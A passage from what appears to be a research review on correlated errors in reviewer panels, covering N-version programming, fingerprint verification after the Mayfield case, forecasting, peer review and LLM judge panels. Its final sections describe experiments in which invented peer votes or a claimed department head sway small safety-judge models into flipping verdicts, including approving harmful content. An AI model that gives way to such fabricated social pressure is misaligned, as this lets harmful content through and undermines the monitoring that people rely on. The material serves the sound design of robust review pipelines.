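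The programs then ran on a million further tests, and the experimenters compared their output with that of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

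Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. In another, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. These were natural errors for people who lacked a particular piece of mathematics, and the programmers made them without copying each other or being misled by the specification.

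Programs that shared a misconception didn't always fail on the same tests. The mistake about cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. The programs used the cosines differently, so they went wrong on different borderline cases. AI reviewers who judge a whole candidate are less likely to diverge in this way, because a shared misconception about the candidate's central step leads directly to the same verdict.

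Testing may also have made the remaining errors more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest that a compiler or ordinary tests tend to catch individual slips, so the faults that survive more often reflect common misunderstandings. Similarly, if the agents that propose candidates in a review pipeline discard the obviously bad ones, the false candidates that reach the reviewers could be unusually persuasive.

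The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said it didn't show that N-version programming was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some of the method's supporters attacked the result anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

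The dispute mattered because engineers were already relying on agreement between programs. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some engineers also argued that two versions would make testing cheaper, because they could assume an output was correct whenever both versions agreed on it. Treating a unanimous panel as proof is the same inference, and shared faults undermine it in both cases.

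More testing might not settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates those systems require, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

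### When more agreement is weaker evidence

Errors can also coincide because something has gone wrong with the whole panel. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that even a small chance of such a failure can make a long run of agreement less convincing than a short one, a result sometimes called the paradox of unanimity.

The simplest example is a Roman pot found in Britain, which could have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. Each positive result after the fifth makes it less likely, because an ordinary British pot should have produced a negative by then.

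The same calculation applies to reviewers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole panel is compromised and endorses everything, perhaps because all its members read the same misleading briefing. Otherwise, each reviewer independently endorses 90% of true candidates and 20% of false ones. The strength of *n* endorsements as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable they are for a true candidate than for a false one:

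(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^*n*) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2^*n*).

| Unanimous endorsements | Likelihood ratio if the panel is never compromised | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 91 | 41 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 58 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 36 |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 13 |

The evidence is strongest at five endorsements. If one candidate in ten is real, five endorsements raise the probability that a given candidate is real to 86%. With ten endorsements the probability is 80%, and with eighty it is close to the original 10%.

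Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern for witnesses at a police line-up, using published error rates. If the odds of guilt start even and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses agree. Even if the chance of bias is one in 10,000, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to condemn.

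A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suspected that they relied heavily on an assumption of independence. That suspicion is justified for the decline after five endorsements, which happens because every reviewer is assumed to have an independent 10% chance of rejecting a true candidate. A long run of endorsements is then improbable unless the panel is compromised. But some true candidates may be so clear that no competent reviewer would reject them. If half are like that, and reviewers endorse the other half 80% of the time, the average endorsement rate is still 90%. The likelihood ratio then peaks at 65, is 56 at ten endorsements, and never falls below 50 however many more are added.

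The limit on the evidence doesn't depend on that assumption. If a panel has a 1% chance of endorsing everything regardless of the facts, unanimity can never multiply the odds by more than 100. An operator who wants stronger evidence has to make the compromise less likely or find a check that it wouldn't affect, because adding reviewers to the same panel can't help. But Gunn and colleagues note that confidence eventually rises again if even the compromised judges respond slightly to the truth.

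### Language models choose the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one, averaged across pairs of models. Random wrong choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

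Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Better reviewers may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch one another's. Some overlaps had no obvious cause. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

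They also had one model mark another's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A reviewer could likewise endorse a false candidate because it would have made the same argument.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found even stronger agreement. They gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because there is little room for disagreement on a question that only one or two models miss.

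A vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and 15 judges with that accuracy and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the models' errors were correlated. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time, but its lead over the vote doesn't prove correlation, since the vote included some much weaker models. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model to believe.

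Some of the shared failures came from the questions. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". In Eckhardt and Lee's terms these questions have a high *θ*, and the effect on the vote is the same whether the cause is in the models or in the material. The remedy does depend on the cause, because a different model couldn't answer without the missing document either.

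### Nine judges worth two votes

How often reviewers choose the same wrong option is a useful measure for multiple-choice questions, but not for verdicts. A reviewer can only endorse or reject, so two reviewers who are both wrong about a candidate always agree. For verdicts, it matters whether reviewers are wrong about the same candidates, which Kohli measured more directly.

Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

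All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. The models all gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that the rate would have been about 0.02% for independent judges. About half of the wrong labels on the 51 pairs came from a shared tendency to see contradictions that most people didn't.

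Ambiguity doesn't explain most of this result. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so these cases were often debatable and a "wrong" label may sometimes have been defensible. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli also simulated independent models that found ambiguous pairs harder. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel.

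Changing the instructions made almost no difference to the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting each model by its measured accuracy. The stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, since combining votes differently can't produce a correct answer that none of the models gave.

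The effective number also does not reliably predict how often a panel will be unanimously wrong. The nine models were wrong 32% of the time on average. With an effective number of 2.18, the estimate is that all nine would be wrong on about 8% of pairs (0.32 to the power 2.18), but they were all wrong on 5%. In the worked example above, the same calculation gave a figure that was far too low. Counting unanimous errors on items with known answers is a more reliable way to measure the rate.

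Adding more models does little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same kinds of tasks and found the panel worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The result depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human opinion instead of a single correct label, the same 32 models did as well as two to four randomly chosen people.

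### What a mixed panel adds

An obvious response is cross-family review, in which the reviewer and the model that produced the candidate come from different developers. The evidence suggests that this helps, but less than one might expect.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping data, used 21 judge configurations that combined models from several families with different prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. At those rates, a panel of any size could be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges if its members came from one family, or 2.9 if they came from different families. The actual panel was equivalent to about 2.6. It was still more accurate than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges.

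Kohli found a much smaller difference. Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 judges, less than the full panel of nine was worth. The full panel beat its best member on only one of the three main tasks, by 0.2 points, which was well within chance.

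The two studies may disagree partly because they define "same family" differently. Several of the pairs in *SynthAVE* presumably differed only in their prompts, and one would expect those to share more errors than Kohli's pairs of separate models. The correlation across families is the more useful number, and it was similar in the two studies (0.34 and 0.39) and high enough to prevent any large gain from independence.

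Choosing panel members for their differences works somewhat better than choosing them by developer. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaged at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, but accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked fifteenth or lower. A strong model that duplicates another strong model's errors adds little to a panel, so a weaker one with different errors can add more. But finding the right replacements requires test cases with known answers.

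People may differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on these tasks. The comparison favours the humans, because the correct label was the majority opinion of human annotators, but it still gives some reason to think that a human reviewer would add more independence to a panel than a tenth model would.

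In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, and such a pair fails together less often than independent programs would. This suggests that an ideal pair of reviewers would also fail on different inputs. Nothing in these measurements indicates that a pair of general-purpose language models comes close to that.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Correlated errors also make it easy to mistake a consistent panel for a good one. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for revising scientific papers, compares AI reviewers with the human committees of a large machine-learning conference. The organisers had two separate committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on 25.9% of them in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Zhao and colleagues had four models rate papers and counted the top quarter as accepted. Many pairs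 of models disagreed less often than the human committees had, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that AI review gives a "more reliable and less random signal" of a paper's quality.

The comparison supports "less random" but not the broader claim. As with Delphi panels, agreement alone doesn't show that the judges are right. The models agreed most closely with others from the same developer, as one would expect if they shared errors as well as good judgement. Some pairs from different developers did very badly. They agreed less often than two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, which would disagree on 37.5% of them.

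In the worked example, consistency is misleading because reviewers would agree most often on the deceptive candidates, which they nearly always get wrong. Two blind reviewers who each endorse a candidate with probability *θ* disagree about it with probability 2*θ*(1 − *θ*). They disagree 27% of the time on ordinary false candidates, which each reviewer endorses 16% of the time, but less than 10% of the time on deceptive ones, which each endorses 95% of the time.

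*APRES* does contain some evidence of validity from a different test. Zhao and colleagues compared the AI ratings with the conferences' actual decisions and found that papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted. A claim about accuracy needs this kind of comparison with something outside the panel. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the earlier experiments found these human decisions to be so variable.

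*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) measured both agreement and accuracy when models decided which papers belonged in a review of existing research. The models agreed strongly with one another, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Their match with the human reviewers' decisions averaged only 0.365 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.347 that older models had reached. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and easy rejections of plainly irrelevant papers probably raise the agreement score. But anyone who saw only the agreement score would have thought the models were much more accurate than they were.

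## Blind and non-blind second opinions among human experts

Second examiners in forensic laboratories disagree with the first verdict less often when they know what it was. Hiding the verdict therefore helps them catch mistakes that a non-blind second opinion would miss, but it helps much less when the evidence itself misleads most examiners. In forecasting, hiding other people's estimates makes each forecaster less accurate but the group's average more accurate. Results from trials in academic peer review seem to conflict on whether earlier scores matter, mainly because the trials tested different things.

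### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators and circulated a digital image of it through Interpol. The FBI Laboratory concluded that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

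The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed most of the people involved for *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Readers can work out from its account what each examiner knew when he endorsed the match.

| Examiner | Role | Earlier opinions he knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green | First examiner | A unit chief's remark, during the comparison, that it looked good |
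| John Massey | Official verifier | That a colleague had already made an identification |
| Michael Wieners | Unit chief who reviewed the result | Green's and Massey's |
| Kenneth Moses | The court's expert | Presumably the FBI's, since the court asked him to review it |

Wieners admitted that knowing the other two verdicts biased him, because he thought highly of both men. He had not fully examined the prints himself. Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished a comparison or gave a formal verdict.

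The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the lack of blinding had caused the error, partly because Moses had reached the same conclusion and had no FBI colleague to offend. That is a good argument against social pressure as the whole explanation, but the FBI's verdict could still have influenced Moses, who was independent of the FBI but probably not blind. Someone who learns that experienced FBI examiners have found a match has reason to expect one, whether or not he works with them.

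The Inspector General named six main causes, and only the unusual similarity of the prints was outside the examiners' control. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of more than 47 million people for the prints most like the one on the bag. Daoud was not in the database, so the search could return only wrong candidates. Ten features of the print on the bag were broadly consistent with both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers.

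The other causes were mistakes that the examiners and the laboratory could have avoided by working more rigorously. After Green found those ten features, he began to see more in the blurred print because Mayfield's print had led him to expect them. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The examiners also relied on tiny details in an image too unclear to show them reliably, and they explained away differences. The upper left part of the print plainly didn't match Mayfield's, so they decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person.

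A blind verifier wouldn't have known Green's verdict, but he would still have seen Mayfield's print and the same resemblance, so he could have used the same circular reasoning. He might have taken the upper left part more seriously, though, if he hadn't known that a colleague had explained it away.

Reviewers who know an earlier verdict can still disagree with it. The Spanish police, who presumably knew of the FBI's match, reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI Laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then its examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that they might have rechecked the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like "the Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

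### What the FBI changed

Before the error, an FBI examiner could choose the colleague who would verify an identification and discuss the case with them. If the verifier declined to confirm it, a supervisor could find another verifier without recording the refusal. Since becoming unit chief in 2001, Wieners had never had to resolve a refused verification, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

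The same office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes two changes. Examiners must now record what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print, which addresses the circular reasoning. The laboratory also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

Blind verification is compulsory mainly for cases where the laboratory reaches a conclusion about only one print. The Inspector General thought a false match was most likely in these cases. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who is less likely to have overheard anything, and supplies unmarked photographs. The laboratory sends exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification as well as identifications. If it sent only identifications, verifiers would know the first verdict as soon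 as they received a case. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first verdict.

An ordinary verifier still knows the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at. The Inspector General had recommended slipping non-matching pairs into a small share of verifications, but the laboratory found that making convincing decoys took too much time.

All the examiners the Inspector General interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely rare before. It is hard to know how much of this change came from blinding, since the laboratory had also tried to make disagreement more acceptable. When two examiners disagree, they exchange notes and try to settle the matter. The case file records the dispute, but the report sent to the police omits it if they settle it. An investigator who reads only the report could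 therefore mistake a negotiated agreement for two conclusions reached independently.

### How many mistakes a blind examiner would catch

After the Mayfield case, researchers at the FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis measured how often fingerprint examiners are wrong. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew that 520 of these pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They took the 224 from difficult comparisons found by searching the prints of 58 million people, so these pairs resembled the kind of candidate that had misled the FBI.

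The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once.

No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examiner would have contradicted all six. This is the best evidence that blind verification can work, but six errors are too few to show that examiners' errors are independent. Six errors distributed at random among 224 pairs would all fall on different pairs about 93% of the time, and a mild correlation between errors would hardly change that percentage.

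The result does show that none of the 224 pairs was as deceptive as Mayfield's and Daoud's prints seem to have been, since a pair that most examiners wrongly matched would have produced a cluster of errors. But with none found among 224, the true share of such pairs could still be as high as about 1.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The volunteers also knew they were taking a test, and may have been more careful or more cautious than at work.

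Wrong exclusions did cluster. On one pair, 15 of 18 examiners said that the prints came from different fingers, although they came from the same one, and nobody made the correct identification. The suspect's print was badly distorted. If a laboratory had drawn three of those 18 at random and kept them apart, the chance that all three would wrongly exclude the pair is

(15 × 14 × 13) / (18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 56%.

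This is what the difficulty model predicts for a deceptive item, here with real experts who never saw one another's answers.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested some of the same examiners months later. These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of true matches the first time. On average, a second examiner working blind would contradict an estimated 81% of all those errors and confirm the other 19%. If the errors had been independent and every examiner equally reliable, the second examiner would have confirmed only about 9%. So the errors are somewhat correlated, though far less than in the panels of language models that Kohli measured.

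When the original examiners saw the same prints again, they repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions. A second look by the same examiner therefore removed most of these errors, but a different examiner was a better check. This is partly because examiners differ in skill. Weak examiners make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be better than the examiner who made the error.

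### Disagreement and context

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports a more direct comparison from firearms examination, where experts judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In a European laboratory's casework, the odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind. If non-blind examiners disagreed 10% of the time, for example, blind ones would disagree about 36% of the time. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

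The same article calls non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it makes one opinion look like two. It describes an examiner who reported a false match on a proficiency test after a colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion confirmed it. This single failure doesn't show much, since a blind colleague might also have confirmed the match. The casework result is stronger evidence of influence, but nobody knows the true answers in real cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiner. The disagreements are still useful because they mark the cases that need another look.

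The psychologist Itiel Dror has shown that an examiner can also pick up an expected answer from the story that comes with the evidence. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in casework about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. The researchers told the experts to ignore this story and judge only the prints. One expert still found a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

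That story was unusually strong. In a companion study, *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) had six experts re-examine their own old cases, some with everyday details such as a suspect's confession and some without. The experts changed 4 of 24 decisions with such details and 2 of 24 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both studies are tiny, and the first is better evidence that context can change experts' decisions than of how often it does.

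### Forecasts that everyone can see

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens to a group's average estimate when its members see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. Each student answered five times. Some saw nothing between rounds, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's answers.

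Students who saw other students' answers converged and became more confident, but their groups became hardly any more accurate. The true value was also more likely to be at the edge of the group's range or outside it. As with Dalkey's panels, anyone who used the spread of the final answers to gauge uncertainty would have been misled.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that the result depends on who sees whose answers. In online experiments with 1,360 people, they placed some participants in networks where everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbours. The average in these groups became more accurate as the answers converged, because people who had started closer to the truth tended to change their answers less. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. The average moved towards that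 person's answer, which improved accuracy only if that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

In both papers, influence narrows the range of answers, but their results differ on whether the centre of the range gets better or worse. Dalkey's observation about people who stand firm explains how either can happen. In a review pipeline, a senior arbiter whose verdict everyone sees first would hold the central person's position.

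In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) studied the question outside the laboratory with Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. Users who looked at more of the other forecasts put less weight on their own information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all the forecasts became less accurate. These users may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so Da and Huang had the site hide the forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The blind forecasts again gave a more accurate average, and in November 2015 Estimize stopped showing users the other forecasts before they entered their own.

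These opposite movements don't require any irrationality. Suppose that three forecasters each have one piece of private evidence, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, with independent errors of variance *σ*². If they forecast blind, each forecast has error variance *σ*², and the average of the three has *σ*²/3. Now suppose that they forecast in turn, and each one averages all the evidence revealed so far. The second forecast has error variance *σ*²/2 and the third *σ*²/3, so the mean for the three forecasters falls from *σ*² to 0.61*σ*². But the average of their forecasts is now

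(11/18)*s*₁ + (5/18)*s*₂ + (2/18)*s*₃,

with error variance (121 + 25 + 4)*σ*²/324, or 0.46*σ*². That is 39% worse than the blind average. The first forecaster's evidence makes up 61% of the result because it has gone into all three forecasts.

In this ideal case, the last forecast alone is exactly as accurate as the blind average. The loss comes from averaging forecasts as if they were independent when they share evidence.

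### Why the peer-review trials disagree

Academic reviewers often see one another's scores. For *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at American medical schools to score 47 research proposals. After scoring a proposal alone, each reviewer saw invented scores attributed to other anonymous reviewers and could then revise. Reviewers changed their scores nearly half the time. Women did so more often than men, and very highly cited scientists less often than others.

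Two randomised trials found no such movement. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers stick to their first score. Some of their 108 participants scored a flawed version of a paper, then revised their scores after seeing a corrected version. Others saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the first scores, but after the correction the two groups' scores were almost the same.

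In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) report a much larger trial at a leading machine-learning conference. For about 1,500 papers on which reviewers disagreed, they arranged for either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to be asked to open the discussion. If the group tended to follow the first speaker, papers with a positive opening should have done better. They found no evidence that the choice of first speaker made a difference.

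The three results are compatible. Liu and colleagues studied the influence of a reviewer's own earlier opinion, and gave people a concrete reason to abandon it. In the conference trial, all the reviewers wrote their reviews before the discussion, and those in both arms could read what everyone thought. The trial varied only who spoke first, so it can't show whether reading the other reviews influenced them. Teplitskiy and colleagues varied what the other reviewers supposedly thought, but they also asked for a revision right after showing the scores, which may have suggested to reviewers that they should consider one.

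Liu and colleagues found no clear effect, but with only 108 participants they could have missed a modest one. None of the three trials compared reviewers who saw another person's verdict before forming any opinion with reviewers who saw no verdict, the comparison most relevant to a cold-start reviewer. Even so, after seeing invented numbers, many of Teplitskiy's reviewers changed scores they had already committed to.

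### What carries over to AI reviewers

The FBI's precautions should also work in AI pipelines, and cold-start review already provides the main one. Decoys also take much less effort in an AI pipeline than they did at the FBI. An operator can mix in old candidates that a test has already refuted, so reviewers have no reason to assume each claim has survived earlier checks. The decoys would also show how often the panel endorses a false claim.

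The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to a second session of the same model. A blind second fingerprint examiner catches most wrong exclusions partly because people differ in training, experience and skill. A second session has the same training and average error rate as the first, so it can't be better than the first in the way a randomly chosen colleague tends to be better than an examiner who made an error. It is closer to the original examiner retaking the test, and examiners who did so repeated 30% of their errors, compared with 19% when a different examiner took it. A model may repeat even more, because a majority vote of three GPT-4o-mini copies was barely more accurate than one copy in Wynn and colleagues' tests.

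Da and Huang's result also depends on forecasters knowing different things. Hiding the other forecasts helped because it kept each user's private information in the average. Ten sessions of one model that read the same code under the same instructions have almost no private information, apart from what one of them happens to notice. An operator could create some by giving the reviewers different material, such as the protocol's specification for one and the history of past fixes for another. Each reviewer would then be less well informed, as Estimize users were when they couldn't see other forecasts.

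## What experiments on blind AI reviewers have found

Hiding other reviewers' verdicts can prevent most of the false alarms that false votes cause in a panel of AI models, but it doesn't remove the errors that the models share. In the most direct test, a panel wrongly flagged 22% of harmless items when its members judged alone, and 100% after they saw false votes. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel judging alone would have flagged only 9%. There is less evidence for giving a model a fresh session to review its own work. A reviewer from another developer does find errors that the first model misses, but this may be because it is a better reviewer.

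### False votes in front of a safety panel

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested six open-weight models on judging whether content is safe. The models were all fairly small and are now out of date. The test used 200 items from each of six datasets, one of which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python process.

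Each model first judged an item alone and then judged it again after reading a message. In the main condition, the message quoted six invented peers who all chose the wrong label, in phrases such as "My current choice is A". In the control condition, the six peers abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

| What the models saw | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms | Panel's false alarms if errors were independent |
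|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| The item again, with six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| The item again, with six false votes | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models judged alone, the panel raised 21.6% as many false alarms as it did after the false votes. Of those 21.6 points, 8.6 would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent. The other 13 arose because the models tended to err on the same items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33, so the six models were equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

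The false votes instead raised the models' individual error rates so far that a majority vote would have failed even if the errors had been independent. Hiding the votes keeps the individual rates down, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by a confusing item.

The panel's false alarms doubled even though the message about other reviewers contained only six lines, each saying that a reviewer had no comment. On three of the datasets, one model's average harm rating for harmless items rose from 0.6 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment can't show whether the mention of other reviewers or the second request caused this. Either way, starting a new session is safer than asking a reviewer again and telling it that others have looked at the item.

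The 100% figure describes a worst case, because the invented peers always agreed and were always wrong. Real reviewers would often be right, and their votes would then help. Hu and Qu measured majority errors, so the figures don't show how often all six models were wrong at the same time when judging alone.

### How the pull grows with each vote

The calculation with Brown and colleagues' figures showed that a single earlier verdict is too weak to explain ten endorsements out of ten. Hu and Qu took harmless items that a model had judged safe and counted how often it changed its verdict to unsafe as false votes accumulated.

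| False votes shown | Verdicts changed by Qwen2.5-7B | Verdicts changed by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (silent peers) | 6% | 44% |
| One | 29% | 78% |
| Two | 27% | 96% |
| Three | 35% | 100% |
| Four | 52% | 100% |
| Five | 72% | 100% |
| Six | 91% | 100% |

Suppose that ten reviewers judge a false candidate in turn, that each would wrongly endorse it 30% of the time if it judged alone, and that their errors are otherwise independent. If every later reviewer gave up correct rejections at Qwen2.5-7B's one-vote rate of 29%, all ten would endorse 0.06% of false candidates. If the rate instead rises with each endorsement as in the table, and stays at 91% after the sixth, the figure is

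0.3 × 0.503 × 0.489 × 0.545 × 0.664 × 0.804 × 0.937^4 ≈ 1.7%.

This is about 27 times as high. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates it is 25%, close to the maximum of 30%, because nearly all later reviewers follow the first. Votes did not cause all of Llama's changes, since it changed 44% of its verdicts even when the peers were silent. Still, the results for these two models show that accumulating endorsements can make unanimous error common, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

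Even among harmless items that a model had given the lowest possible harm rating, 86% of verdicts changed to unsafe after six false votes. Telling the model afterwards to think independently did not fully reverse the effect, so it is better not to show it the votes at all. Hu and Qu could test this instruction properly only on Qwen2.5-7B, which returned to its original verdict in 44% of cases.

### Why "unsafe" was more persuasive than "safe"

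When its peers contradicted it, a model switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. False votes therefore only slightly raised the rate at which the panel missed harmful items, from 6.3% to 7.7%.

Part of this difference comes from how the cases were distributed. Two models, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, called almost everything unsafe as soon as the silent peers appeared. That left them almost no verdicts that could move to "unsafe", but they supplied 44% of the cases in which a model could have moved to "safe", and they never moved in any of them. Without these two models, the rates are 75% toward "unsafe" and 30% toward "safe". Most of the remaining difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen2.5-7B followed nearly every push in either direction. Qwen2.5-32B kept its verdict in most cases, but moved to "safe" slightly more often than to "unsafe".

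Hu and Qu did not establish a cause. One plausible cause is that developers train chat models to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, so a warning reinforces an existing bias towards flagging content. The prompt may have added to this bias, because it asked whether the content was "unsafe or harmful" and listed the flag as the first option. Despite this caution, when a supposed department head vouched for harmful content, Qwen2.5-7B changed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B changed 76%.

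Reviewers might be easier to push towards endorsing a reported software flaw than towards rejecting it, because endorsing it also means raising an alarm. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) offers some indirect support for this, citing work by Jain and colleagues in which AI judges recognised 96% of good outputs but fewer than 25% of bad ones. A reviewer with the same tendency to approve what it reads would endorse most false reports.

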